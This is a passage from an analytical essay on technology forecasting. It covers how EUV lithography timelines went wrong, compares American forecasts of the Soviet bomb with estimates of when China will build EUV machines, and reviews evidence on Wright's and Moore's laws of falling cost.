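The required power was uncertain. An Intel manager cited in Semiconductor Engineering wanted about 1,000 watts for the most demanding layers, four times the usual target. Chipmakers eventually started production with far less, and ASML has kept raising the power since. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (2024), by ASML engineers, credits the jump to over 500 watts with raising the new machine's output by 60 wafers an hour. Van Gerven wrote in January 2025 that power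 would double to 600 watts that year, which suggests that most machines then in use had about 300.

### The people who expected too little

Some forecasts instead underestimated progress. In 1986 researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed an early form of EUV lithography to the US government. VerWey quotes a reviewer's reply that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* (2003) gives 0.1 micrometres as the half pitch of memory chips for 2003, 17 years after the proposal.

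In 1997 a task force of the American industry consortium SEMATECH ranked the candidates to succeed DUV, and EUV came fourth. Its three preferred methods all failed:

- X-ray proximity lithography had no lenses or mirrors to shrink the image, so the pattern on the mask had to be as small as the pattern on the chip. Canon, which had invested heavily in it, decided in 2000 to stop.
- Electron projection was too slow, because the current in the beam limited how many wafers it could expose. ASML closed its joint venture in 2001, and Nikon ended its own effort in 2005.
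- Ion projection had the same problem with speed, and reliable ion sources were large and expensive.

The ranking turned out to be a poor guide, but it was defensible in 1997. IBM and others had been working on X-rays for longer, and people had used both X-rays and electron beams to make working devices with features below 100 nm, though slowly and over small areas. McLellan recalls an IBM engineer saying, a few years before 2014, that EUV was still less advanced than X-ray lithography had been when IBM abandoned it.

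In 2005 a keynote speaker at an industry conference predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Nine years later, McLellan predicted on SemiWiki that EUV would never work economically. He wrongly thought a factory would need a couple of gigawatts to run the light source, more than a thousand times what an EUV machine actually uses. But he was right that the masks lacked a good pellicle, a thin protective film that keeps dust out of focus, and Shilov listed this as an unsolved problem in 2016.

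These sceptics were right to expect a long delay, but they had much weaker evidence for their claim that EUV would never succeed commercially. If they had said in 2005 only that nobody would make money from EUV for ten years, they would have been right, and more accurate than Intel, the toolmakers or the roadmap. Repeated delays show that a schedule is unreliable, not that a technology will fail. The X-ray and EUV programmes both had them, and only X-ray lithography was a dead end.

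Wrongly dismissing EUV hurt toolmakers more than chipmakers. A chipmaker that ignored EUV in 2005 could still buy the machines later. Even Intel, which spent the most on EUV early, used it in production four years after Samsung and TSMC, a delay VerWey attributes to wider manufacturing problems. A toolmaker that stopped developing EUV could not, in practice, return to it, and ASML is now the only company that sells EUV machines.

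### How the older method removed the urgency

The industry also needed EUV less than it had expected. The roadmaps of the 1990s assumed that DUV would soon reach its physical limits and that Moore's law would stop without a replacement, but chipmakers kept using 193 nm light for about fifteen years longer than planned.

Chipmakers intended to move next to DUV light of 157 nm. The 2001 edition of the ITRS listed it for chips with a half pitch of 90 nm, due in 2004, and 65 nm, due in 2007. The 2003 edition moved it to 65 and 45 nm, with the latter due in 2010. The shorter wavelength required calcium fluoride lenses, and chipmakers had trouble getting good enough calcium fluoride, as well as suitable resists and pellicles. Forecasters dropped 157 nm soon after 2005, and it never entered production. The 2004 date is now at least 22 years too early, and nobody is still developing the technology.

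| Half pitch and year due | Main candidates in 2001 | Main candidates in 2003 | What most chipmakers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm, 2004 | 193 nm, 157 nm | 193 nm | 193 nm |
| 65 nm, 2007 | 157 nm, EUV, electron projection | 193 nm (dry or immersion), 157 nm, electron projection | 193 nm |
| 45 nm, 2010 | EUV, electron projection | 193 nm immersion, 157 nm, EUV, electron projection | 193 nm immersion |
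| 32 nm, 2013 | EUV, electron projection | EUV, 157 nm immersion, electron projection | 193 nm immersion, with more than one mask per layer |

Immersion lithography was the main reason 157 nm lithography became unnecessary. Engineers filled the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which has a refractive index of 1.44 for 193 nm light. This raises the largest possible numerical aperture from 1 to 1.44 and has the same effect as shortening the wavelength to 193 ÷ 1.44, or 134 nm. With k₁ at its limit of 0.25, the smallest printable half pitch is 48 nm for dry 193 nm light, 39 nm for dry 157 nm light, and about 34 nm for 193 nm light in water. Immersion therefore improved resolution more than the new wavelength would have, and chipmakers could keep most of their existing lenses, masks and chemicals.

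Some experts had allowed for such a surprise. Levinson (2002) wrote that the industry would need EUV or another new method from 45 nm onwards unless some invention significantly changed optical lithography. A year later Halfhill warned that unforeseen advances in DUV could delay EUV, and noted that scientists had once doubted whether light could print features smaller than a micrometre. By the end of 2003 ITRS stated that immersion might make 157 nm unnecessary and that EUV would probably come later than the 45 nm generation. ITRS issued a correction because its chart had at first omitted EUV from the list for 45 nm.

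Chipmakers go below the limit for a single exposure by splitting each pattern between two or more masks, a method called multiple patterning. One mask prints every other line and the next fills in the gaps. The extra steps cost time and money. ASML estimates that making a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and only nine with EUV. ("7 nm" is a trade name for a generation of chips whose finest lines are about 20 nm wide.) But multiple patterning worked well enough for the industry to meet many of its density targets without EUV. The 2001 edition of the ITRS set a target half pitch of 22 nm for memory chips in 2016, and Samsung began mass-producing chips with a finer half pitch that year using DUV.

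It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from reduced need and how much from technical difficulty. VerWey writes that the success of DUV had made EUV research less urgent by the early 2000s, while Van Gerven mainly blames the light source. Each is probably right about a different period. Before about 2010 chipmakers had a cheaper alternative, so even a working EUV machine might have sold poorly. By 2012 multiple patterning was becoming expensive, and three customers were willing to commit $6 billion to get EUV sooner. Lack of demand cannot explain much of the seven more years it took.

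The roadmap's forecast of when extreme ultraviolet lithography would be needed was wrong for a different reason from its forecast of supply. The planners correctly worked out how small features would have to be, but the need also depended on when the existing method would fail. They predicted this about fourteen years too early because they underestimated how far engineers could extend that method.

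### High numerical aperture

ASML's next generation of machines keeps the wavelength the same and uses larger mirrors to collect a wider cone of light. This raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, so by the formula above the machine can print features 40% smaller in one exposure. *EUV lithography*, a 2025 talk by the ASML researcher Yen, says these "high-NA" machines became available in 2024. They cost around $350 million each. VerWey gives that as the price of EUV machines in general, but the news report he cites is about the high-NA model.

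Intel was again the most eager customer. In January 2022 it ordered the production version and said it expected to use high-NA machines in manufacturing from 2025. It received the first machine at the end of 2023. But its 18A process, which went into volume production in late 2025, used the existing EUV machines. By then Intel had assigned high-NA to its next process, 14A, with trial production planned for 2027. If Intel keeps to that date, its 2022 forecast will have been about two years too early on a three-year horizon, a relative error of roughly 65%, compared with 230% for its 2003 forecast.

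TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, brought in a high-NA machine for research but said in 2025 that its A14 process, due in 2028, would not need one. Its engineers had found ways to get further improvements from the EUV machines the company already owned.

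## Estimating when a follower will catch up: the Soviet bomb and Chinese EUV machines

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, because export controls forbid it, so Chinese firms are trying to build their own. To estimate when they will succeed, a forecaster can start from the time another firm took to do the same job, which was not known when the roadmaps were written. American officials had a similar starting point in 1945, when they began estimating how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb.

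The forecaster measures how long the leader took to get from one milestone to another, such as from the start of a serious programme to the first test, and adds that time to the date when the follower reached the earlier milestone. They then adjust the result for the follower's science and industry, its access to materials, the priority its government gives the work, and what it can learn from the leader, openly or by theft.

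Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* puts the American bomb effort at three and a half years. In 1945 Stalin decided to push for a bomb, so counting from August of that year gives an unadjusted forecast of early 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about six months later, on 29 August 1949. If the American effort is instead counted from September 1942, when the government made its major commitment, the forecast is mid-1948, a little over a year too early. Either forecast would have been more accurate than most of those American experts made.

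### The forecasts of a Soviet bomb

The forecasts below come from Gordin and from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). As before, a negative error means the forecast was too late.

| Forecast made | By | Date forecast | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Groves | 1950 or 1953 with a major effort; 1952–1955 at a peacetime pace | −1 or −4; −3 to −6 |
| October 1945 | General Groves | 1950–1965 | −1 to −16 |
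| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 1951 | −2 |
| November 1945 | General Groves | 1960–1965, more likely 1965 | −11 to −16 |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Late 1947 | +2 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 | −2 |
| October 1946 | The CIA's predecessor | 1950–1953 | 0 to −4 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 | At least −1 |
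| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer | Not "for a long time to come" | No date to score |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | At least 1952, perhaps after 1970 | −3 to −20 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | −1 |
| July 1948 to August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest; mid-1953 most probable | −1; −4 |
| November 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | 1952 | −3 |

Groves's first forecast was better than his reputation suggests. He told War Department officials that the Soviets would need three years for the science and, with a major effort, five for the industrial problems. It is unclear whether he meant those periods to overlap. The Soviets did make a major effort, so if he did mean that, his forecast was 1950, only a year too late. Two months after that forecast, he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy.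 They had a bomb in less than four years, though they worked in great secrecy.

The CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Mid-1953 was almost four years away, so the error was nearly −100% of the horizon, the worst possible. American forecasts of the American bomb had become more accurate relative to their horizons as the date approached, but forecasts of the Soviet bomb became less accurate.

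We cannot tell whether the US Air Force was the best forecaster, because Gordin gives no date for its forecast or the Navy's, and Steury does not mention an Air Force estimate. Gordin writes that the Air Force favoured a short timescale, since it would be the main service delivering nuclear weapons, while the Navy favoured a long one, perhaps because it feared becoming obsolete. Almost everyone else guessed too late, so the Air Force may well have come closer than most. But early forecasts could also be wrong, and Vandenberg's first guess missed by nearly two years.

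### Why the best-informed people guessed late

Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to forecast later, less accurate dates. Unlike most commentators, Groves knew that a British-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and doubted that an economy ruined by war could build an entire nuclear industry.

The pattern is suggestive but is based on about a dozen people. Laurence had less access than Compton and gave nearly the same date. Gordin also places the CIA outside the Manhattan Project's inner circle, whereas Steury reports that many of the CIA's nuclear analysts had come from the project's intelligence section.

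The secret about uranium was true but misleading. The shortage did slow the Soviets down, but people thought uranium was rare mainly because nobody had much reason to look for it. Groves also seems to have ignored espionage, although he knew more about Soviet spying on his project than any other forecaster. In 1950, CIA analysts still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from the spying.

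Groves had judged what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances. Gordin thinks his biggest omission was Stalin, who could force a poor country to put the bomb ahead of its people's needs, take factories from occupied Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia.

Gordin therefore argues that the physicists came closer partly for the wrong reasons. They thought the main secret was the physics, which Soviet scientists could work out in a few years. Groves thought it was the industry, which did hold the Soviets back. The physicists' date was closer because Stalin could speed up construction by force, which neither they nor Groves had allowed for.

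That is fair to physicists who considered only the science, but less fair to Bethe and Seitz. By Gordin's own account, they assessed each country's incentives, technological ability and uranium supply as well as its scientific talent. They considered the right factors, but their estimate was still about two years too late.

Many of these forecasters also didn't specify what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or holding a stockpile. People who meant different events could all say "five years", and this apparent agreement made the estimate look more reliable than it was. They also kept saying "five years" as time passed, so the predicted date moved from 1950 in 1945 to 1953 in 1948. The CIA's last forecast included both dates.

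### How the CIA made its estimate

Analysts in the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates based their forecasts on the American project's timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb just over 31 months later. Adding that interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb.

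The calculation was sound, and its starting point was only slightly wrong. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. Such a close result is partly luck, but it suggests that matching stages was a good way to forecast this case.

But the analysts treated this result as the worst case. They thought a shortage of uranium and controls on exports to the Soviet Union would slow the programme, and by December 1947 they doubted a bomb was possible before 1953. Steury writes that their forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise.

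The analysts had evidence that the Soviet uranium shortage was less severe than they believed. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The Soviets could use the calcium to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and there was no plausible non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported the report. The analysts saw that this implied a programme too large for known Soviet uranium reserves. Instead of concluding that their figure for the reserves was wrong, they concluded that the programme must be going badly.

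That figure came from prewar geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that Soviet reserves were larger than previously thought, but it did not change its estimated date for the first Soviet bomb.

One CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, were not used to comparing reports from secret sources with what looked like hard data. He also notes that none of the office's roughly 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. He criticises the analysts for giving too little weight to the German scientists working in the Soviet Union, though he probably overrates German expertise. He describes Werner Heisenberg as on the verge of building a bomb in 1945, which is hard to reconcile with how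 little Germany had built.

### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) dates its completion to early 2025. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped build it by reverse-engineering older machines. Asia Times reports that Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and that people involved compared the project to the Manhattan Project.

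The Chinese prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* says precision optics, which ASML buys from the German firm Carl Zeiss, remain a major difficulty.

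Both dates refer to the prototype's first working chips. ASML's machines took 13 years to go from that stage to producing chips in volume. Some later accounts confuse the two stages. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* describes the prototype as already able to produce advanced chips, and The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for starting mass production.

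*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026. In October a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source performed far below what chipmakers need.

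### Adding ASML's time to China's start

The most explicit outside forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. It estimates in two ways when Chinese EUV machines will be used for large-scale commercial production of 5 nm or more advanced chips.

One estimate applies the industry's whole development time to China. The EUV LLC consortium formed in 1997, and TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 23 years later. If serious Chinese work began in 2015, when the government made EUV a goal, the estimate is 2038. If it began in 2021, when Huawei took a central role, the estimate is 2044.

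The other calculation compares machines, much as the CIA compared reactors. The forecasters judged that China's 2025 prototype was comparable to the test machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML and its customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach 5 nm production. The same interval would put Chinese production at 5 nm between 2037 and 2039.

The estimated catch-up date depends heavily on how far behind China is now. Matching the 2025 prototype to machines from 2006 to 2008 implies a gap of 17 to 19 years. ASML's chief executive suggested 10 to 15 years in 2024. Analysts at the bank UBS put China's lithography programme at roughly ASML's 2004 stage, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, which makes the gap about 22 years. In the AI Futures Project's calculation, those alternatives would move the date to between 2030 and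 2042.

The forecasters then listed reasons their dates could be earlier or later, but didn't estimate how much each would shift them. China knows which approaches failed, so it can skip ASML's early work with xenon and go straight to tin droplets. It can hire experienced engineers, steal designs, buy second-hand parts and use AI to write software. Its main state chip fund has $48 billion to invest in its current phase. But China's suppliers are much less experienced than ASML's. Chinese firms make less than 1% of the resists used even for older DUV machines, and chipmakers have been reluctant to risk their production on domestic lithography tools.

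The same forecasters expected China to reach large-scale 7 nm production with its own immersion DUV machines between 2032 and 2038. About a month after the forecast, *The Information* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion machines, with the first deliveries due in 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

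That was premature, because starting to make the machines comes before using them for 7 nm chips on a large scale. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards limited commercial deployment, and James says the planned output is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The forecasters had also known of a reported plan to begin mass production in 2027. Still, deliveries in 2026 would be ahead of that plan, and UBS expects high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years. The evidence therefore points towards the early end of the forecasters' range, or possibly before it.

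### Which event each forecast refers to

Some forecasting questions define the event more precisely than others. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), participants gave a 45% chance that before 2030 a Chinese organisation would produce an EUV machine that could process at least 90 wafers an hour. Machines built only for research did not count. Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) requires the machine to be "fully functional", a criterion that a single prototype might meet.

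| Forecast made | By | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | RAND Forecasting Initiative participants | Machine capable of 90 wafers an hour | 45% chance before 2030 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus forecasters | "Fully functional" machine | Median November 2027 |
| Reported December 2025 | Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| Reported December 2025 | People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
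| March 2026 | Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis | "Pre-commercial" machines | By 2030 |
| April 2026 | Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University | High-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial 5 nm production | 2037–2044 |
| September 2026 | UBS | Viable alternative to ASML's machines | Not before about 2036 |
| October 2026 | Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029–2031 |

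Many of these forecasts are compatible. If China made a working chip with the prototype in 2030 and began large-scale production in 2038, Patel, Ahn, the AI Futures Project and the government's insiders would all be right. For 13 years, ASML had machines that could count as "pre-commercial".

The RAND participants' forecast conflicts most clearly with the later outside estimates. They concern slightly different events, since a machine that processes 90 wafers an hour need not be reliable or cheap enough for a factory, but the participants' 45% chance before 2030 now looks too high. Participants in a companion question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), gave a 37% chance of a high-volume immersion machine before 2026. That did not happen, as first deliveries were still pending in July 2026. The forecast's Brier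 score is about 0.14, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

Vague wording has also made some forecasts look more precise than they are. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) gives 2030 in the headline, but the professor it quotes said only that such a company could emerge within a decade. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* reports that the head of the American chip designer Nvidia expects such tools by 2030, but "advanced" could mean either immersion DUV or EUV.

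### Errors that could recur

Forecasters could again underestimate what a determined government can do. The Manhattan Project was already an all-out effort, and Gordin notes that no country has since built a bomb faster. ASML, however, went through years when money was short and chipmakers could manage without EUV, so China might develop EUV faster than ASML did by never pausing. It could save less time in the later stages, when ASML's customers were already paying it to hurry.

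Analysts could also rely too heavily on a single bottleneck. The CIA's were so sure of the uranium shortage that they explained away the calcium shipments. Analysts today could make the same mistake with Zeiss's mirrors if they dismissed evidence of good Chinese optics because they thought such optics impossible. Mirrors are probably a more reliable bottleneck than uranium, though. The Soviets only had to find ore already in the ground, whereas China has to learn to make something that only one company makes well enough.

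Forecasters can ignore stolen knowledge, as Groves did, but they can also easily overrate it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of its EUV machines had reached China, which ASML denied. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that engineers with access to a machine could learn about its parts and some design choices, but not how to integrate the parts, manage suppliers or keep the machine running. The difficulty firms had in copying BASF's ammonia process in the 1920s supports this view. The Soviet bomb is weaker evidence against it, because a test device has to work only once, not every day for years like an EUV machine.

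Public claims of progress are no more trustworthy than they were in the 1940s. The Soviet foreign minister hinted in November 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret, almost two years before the first Soviet test. Ahn told Jo that China may be publicising its prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Nvidia also has an interest, because it wants to sell chips to China and its chief executive's argument that China will soon have its own tools weakens the case for restricting those sales.

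Forecasters may keep repeating "a decade" for Chinese EUV machines, as the CIA kept repeating "five years" for the Soviet bomb. Ahn used the figure in April 2026 and UBS used it in September. In October, Jo reported that experts doubted China could build a viable machine within the next decade. Ahn was one of the experts Jo interviewed, so these are not three independent opinions. If forecasters still say "a decade" in 2029 without new evidence, they will have repeated the CIA's mistake.

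The leader can also affect when the follower catches up. American and British firms had less reason to hurry with synthetic ammonia while they could buy nitrate from Chile, and Chinese chipmakers have less reason to use domestic lithography tools while they can buy ASML's. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein, applies this argument to the MATCH Act, a proposal in the US Congress to ban sales of immersion machines to China. The Senate version would also stop ASML from servicing the estimated 350 advanced machines already there. @lithos_graphein thinks the servicing ban would give a Chinese toolmaker access to those machines' operating data, which it could use to develop its own machines. The claim that continued sales would block Chinese competitors "forever" is too strong, since a Shanghai company has reportedly begun production while some sales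 continue. But China's progress does depend partly on what Congress and the Dutch government decide, and the AI Futures Project's calculation doesn't account for those decisions.

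## Extrapolating trends, and how that compares with expert judgement

Trend extrapolation needs only past figures for a technology's cost or performance, whereas forecasters estimating when China will catch up with ASML had to learn a great deal about one machine. Because extrapolation follows a fixed procedure, researchers can apply it to thousands of past cases and count how often it would have worked, which they cannot do for General Groves's judgement.

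### Two laws of falling cost

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a fixed share each time the total number built doubles. This regularity, known as Wright's law or the experience curve, is

c = a × Q^(−b)

where c is the cost of a unit, Q is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, as in Wright's aircraft, b is about 0.32. When the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11. To cut the cost by another 20%, the factory then has to make a second thousand.

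Generalised Moore's law leaves production out and assumes that cost changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wrote it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, or average yearly change in y. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The last term, n(t), is a random shock, and its standard deviation, K, measures how far the cost typically deviates from the trend in one year.

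Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage of materials raises this year's price by 10%, the forecast starts from the higher price and includes no extra fall to offset the increase. A forecaster who drew a straight line through all the past data would expect the price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

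### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond forecast by taking the latest cost and adding the average drift of the past m years for each year ahead. If τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. A forecast with the wrong slope moves further from the truth every year, and a longer record reduces this part of the error. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K from a few years of data.

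Suppose a technology's cost strays from its trend by about 10% in a typical year. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes will typically be off by a factor of about 2.2, compared with about 1.5 for a forecast based on sixteen. More history helps a lot, but even a perfect estimate of the trend would leave errors from future shocks.

They tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what followed. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, each using only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. A shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, and when they added a parameter for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They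 had chosen the parameter's value to fit those same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Beyond 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

The choice of technologies also made the test easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement. Nuclear electricity was one of them, because its cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop.

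Their example is solar modules, which cost $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. From 33 yearly changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and calculated about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula gives a median price of about 15 cents a watt for 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.18.

That range is wide, and turning it into a date makes it wider. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and on average got no cheaper. The trend lines cross in 2024. But if we apply their formula to a rival whose price never varies, the probability that solar is cheaper is about 10% in 2018 and about 70% in 2030, and does not reach 90% until about 2045. A small error in the drift moves the crossing point by years, because the lines converge slowly.

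### Which law forecasts better

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well six formulas would have predicted the costs of 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual cost, so predicting double the true cost counts the same as predicting half.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that used only annual output, to capture economies of scale, did worse over short periods, while one that combined annual and cumulative output did worse over long ones. The formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The likely cause is overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable parts matches chance patterns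 in past data that do not recur.

Forecast accuracy differed about ten times more between technologies than between laws. Any of the laws would have predicted the cost of beer or aluminium well and the cost of a volatile product badly.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, using the random-walk versions of both laws. Wright's law was again only slightly better. Its advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar error in the same direction.

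| Study | Technologies | Laws compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 | Six | Wright's best, Moore's close behind |
| Farmer and Lafond | 53 | Moore's only | Errors grow predictably with the horizon |
| Lafond and colleagues | 51 | Wright's and Moore's | Wright's slightly better |

The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws agree. If cumulative output grows by a constant percentage each year, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, cumulative output of solar modules doubled about every 2.2 years, and each doubling cut the price by about 23%. Together these imply a fall of about 11% a year, which matches the observed prices. Cumulative output is a running total, so it grows smoothly even when annual output jumps around. Most technologies in these databases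 follow the same pattern.

These tests also favored Wright's law, because the researchers gave it the true figures for later production. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and any error there would add to the error in cost. Moore's law is therefore simpler and about as good for an ordinary forecast of cost in a given year. Wright's law is more useful to a government that wants to know how costs will change if it orders far more than usual, but only if extra production causes the fall in cost.

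### American war production

Peacetime data can hardly settle whether rising production causes costs to fall. Low prices attract buyers, so falling costs can also cause production to rise. When output grows steadily, the effect of experience looks the same as the effect of time.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American munitions production in the Second World War to separate the two. The armed forces ordered weapons for battle, with little regard to price, and orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, one of their examples, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. If the rate of production had been the main cause, labour per car should have risen again.

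They analysed three data sets. The last column below shows how much cost falls when cumulative output doubles, after removing the effect of time.

| Data | Share of the fall credited to time | Share left for experience | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit: 152 monthly series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 33% | About 67% | About 14% |
| Unit cost: over 500 military products | 60% | About 40% | About 4% |
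| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 54% | About 46% | About 7% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) keeps the conclusion of its earlier version that experience and time contributed about equally to falling costs. The labour figures come overwhelmingly from aircraft, which were improving unusually fast and were also the product Wright had proposed his law for. Wright ran American aircraft production during the war and reputedly used the law to forecast its costs.

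This is the best available evidence on how mobilisation affects costs, and it suggests the effect is real but modest. By these estimates, a government that raised cumulative output tenfold would, through experience, cut labour per unit by about 39% but total unit cost by only about 12%. A planner who relied on a peacetime experience curve could therefore expect too much from a large order, because some of the improvement the curve attributes to production would have happened anyway.

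The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared from that data, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out their main result. They also had no monthly figures for research spending, which grew very fast during the war. Wartime research may explain some of what they credit to time, so a country at peace should not assume it would get that half of the fall in costs without funding research. The effect of experience may also partly reflect new machinery. An earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships, which they cite, found that investment in equipment explained much of what looked like learning.

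American munitions became cheaper during the same years that the atomic bomb cost five times its estimate. The munitions factories were making products they already knew how to make, whereas most of Groves's spending went on building first-of-a-kind plants.

### Why a trend cannot date a first arrival

Forecasters can't use Wright's law before production starts, because the formula gives no cost when cumulative output is zero and they have to measure the cost of the first unit themselves. Moore's law needs at least a few years of prices. Neither law could have helped BASF predict in 1909 when its first factory would open, or helped the Military Policy Committee predict in 1942 when the uranium plants would start.

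Ammonia does appear in the databases, and Farmer and Lafond estimate its rate of improvement at about 7% a year, from 13 yearly figures. Most of their chemical data come from a collection published in 1972, so the series almost certainly begins decades after Oppau opened. By then a forecaster could have predicted the price of ammonia reasonably well, but the arrival of industrial production, which was harder to forecast, had happened long before.

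Forecasters can extrapolate a trend to estimate when a technology will cross a threshold, such as the year it becomes cheaper than its rival. This may be the date that matters for a technology that people already make but cannot yet afford to use widely, as was the case with solar power for decades. Forecasters still have to know the threshold, which can move, as it did for EUV while chipmakers kept extending the older lithography.

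Performance can also follow a trend before anybody sells the product. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found that technologies improved substantially before commercial production began. This weakens Wright's law as an explanation, but it lets forecasters extrapolate the trend while a technology is still in the laboratory. Forecasters have since extrapolated trends in AI's computing power and the length of the tasks it can complete.

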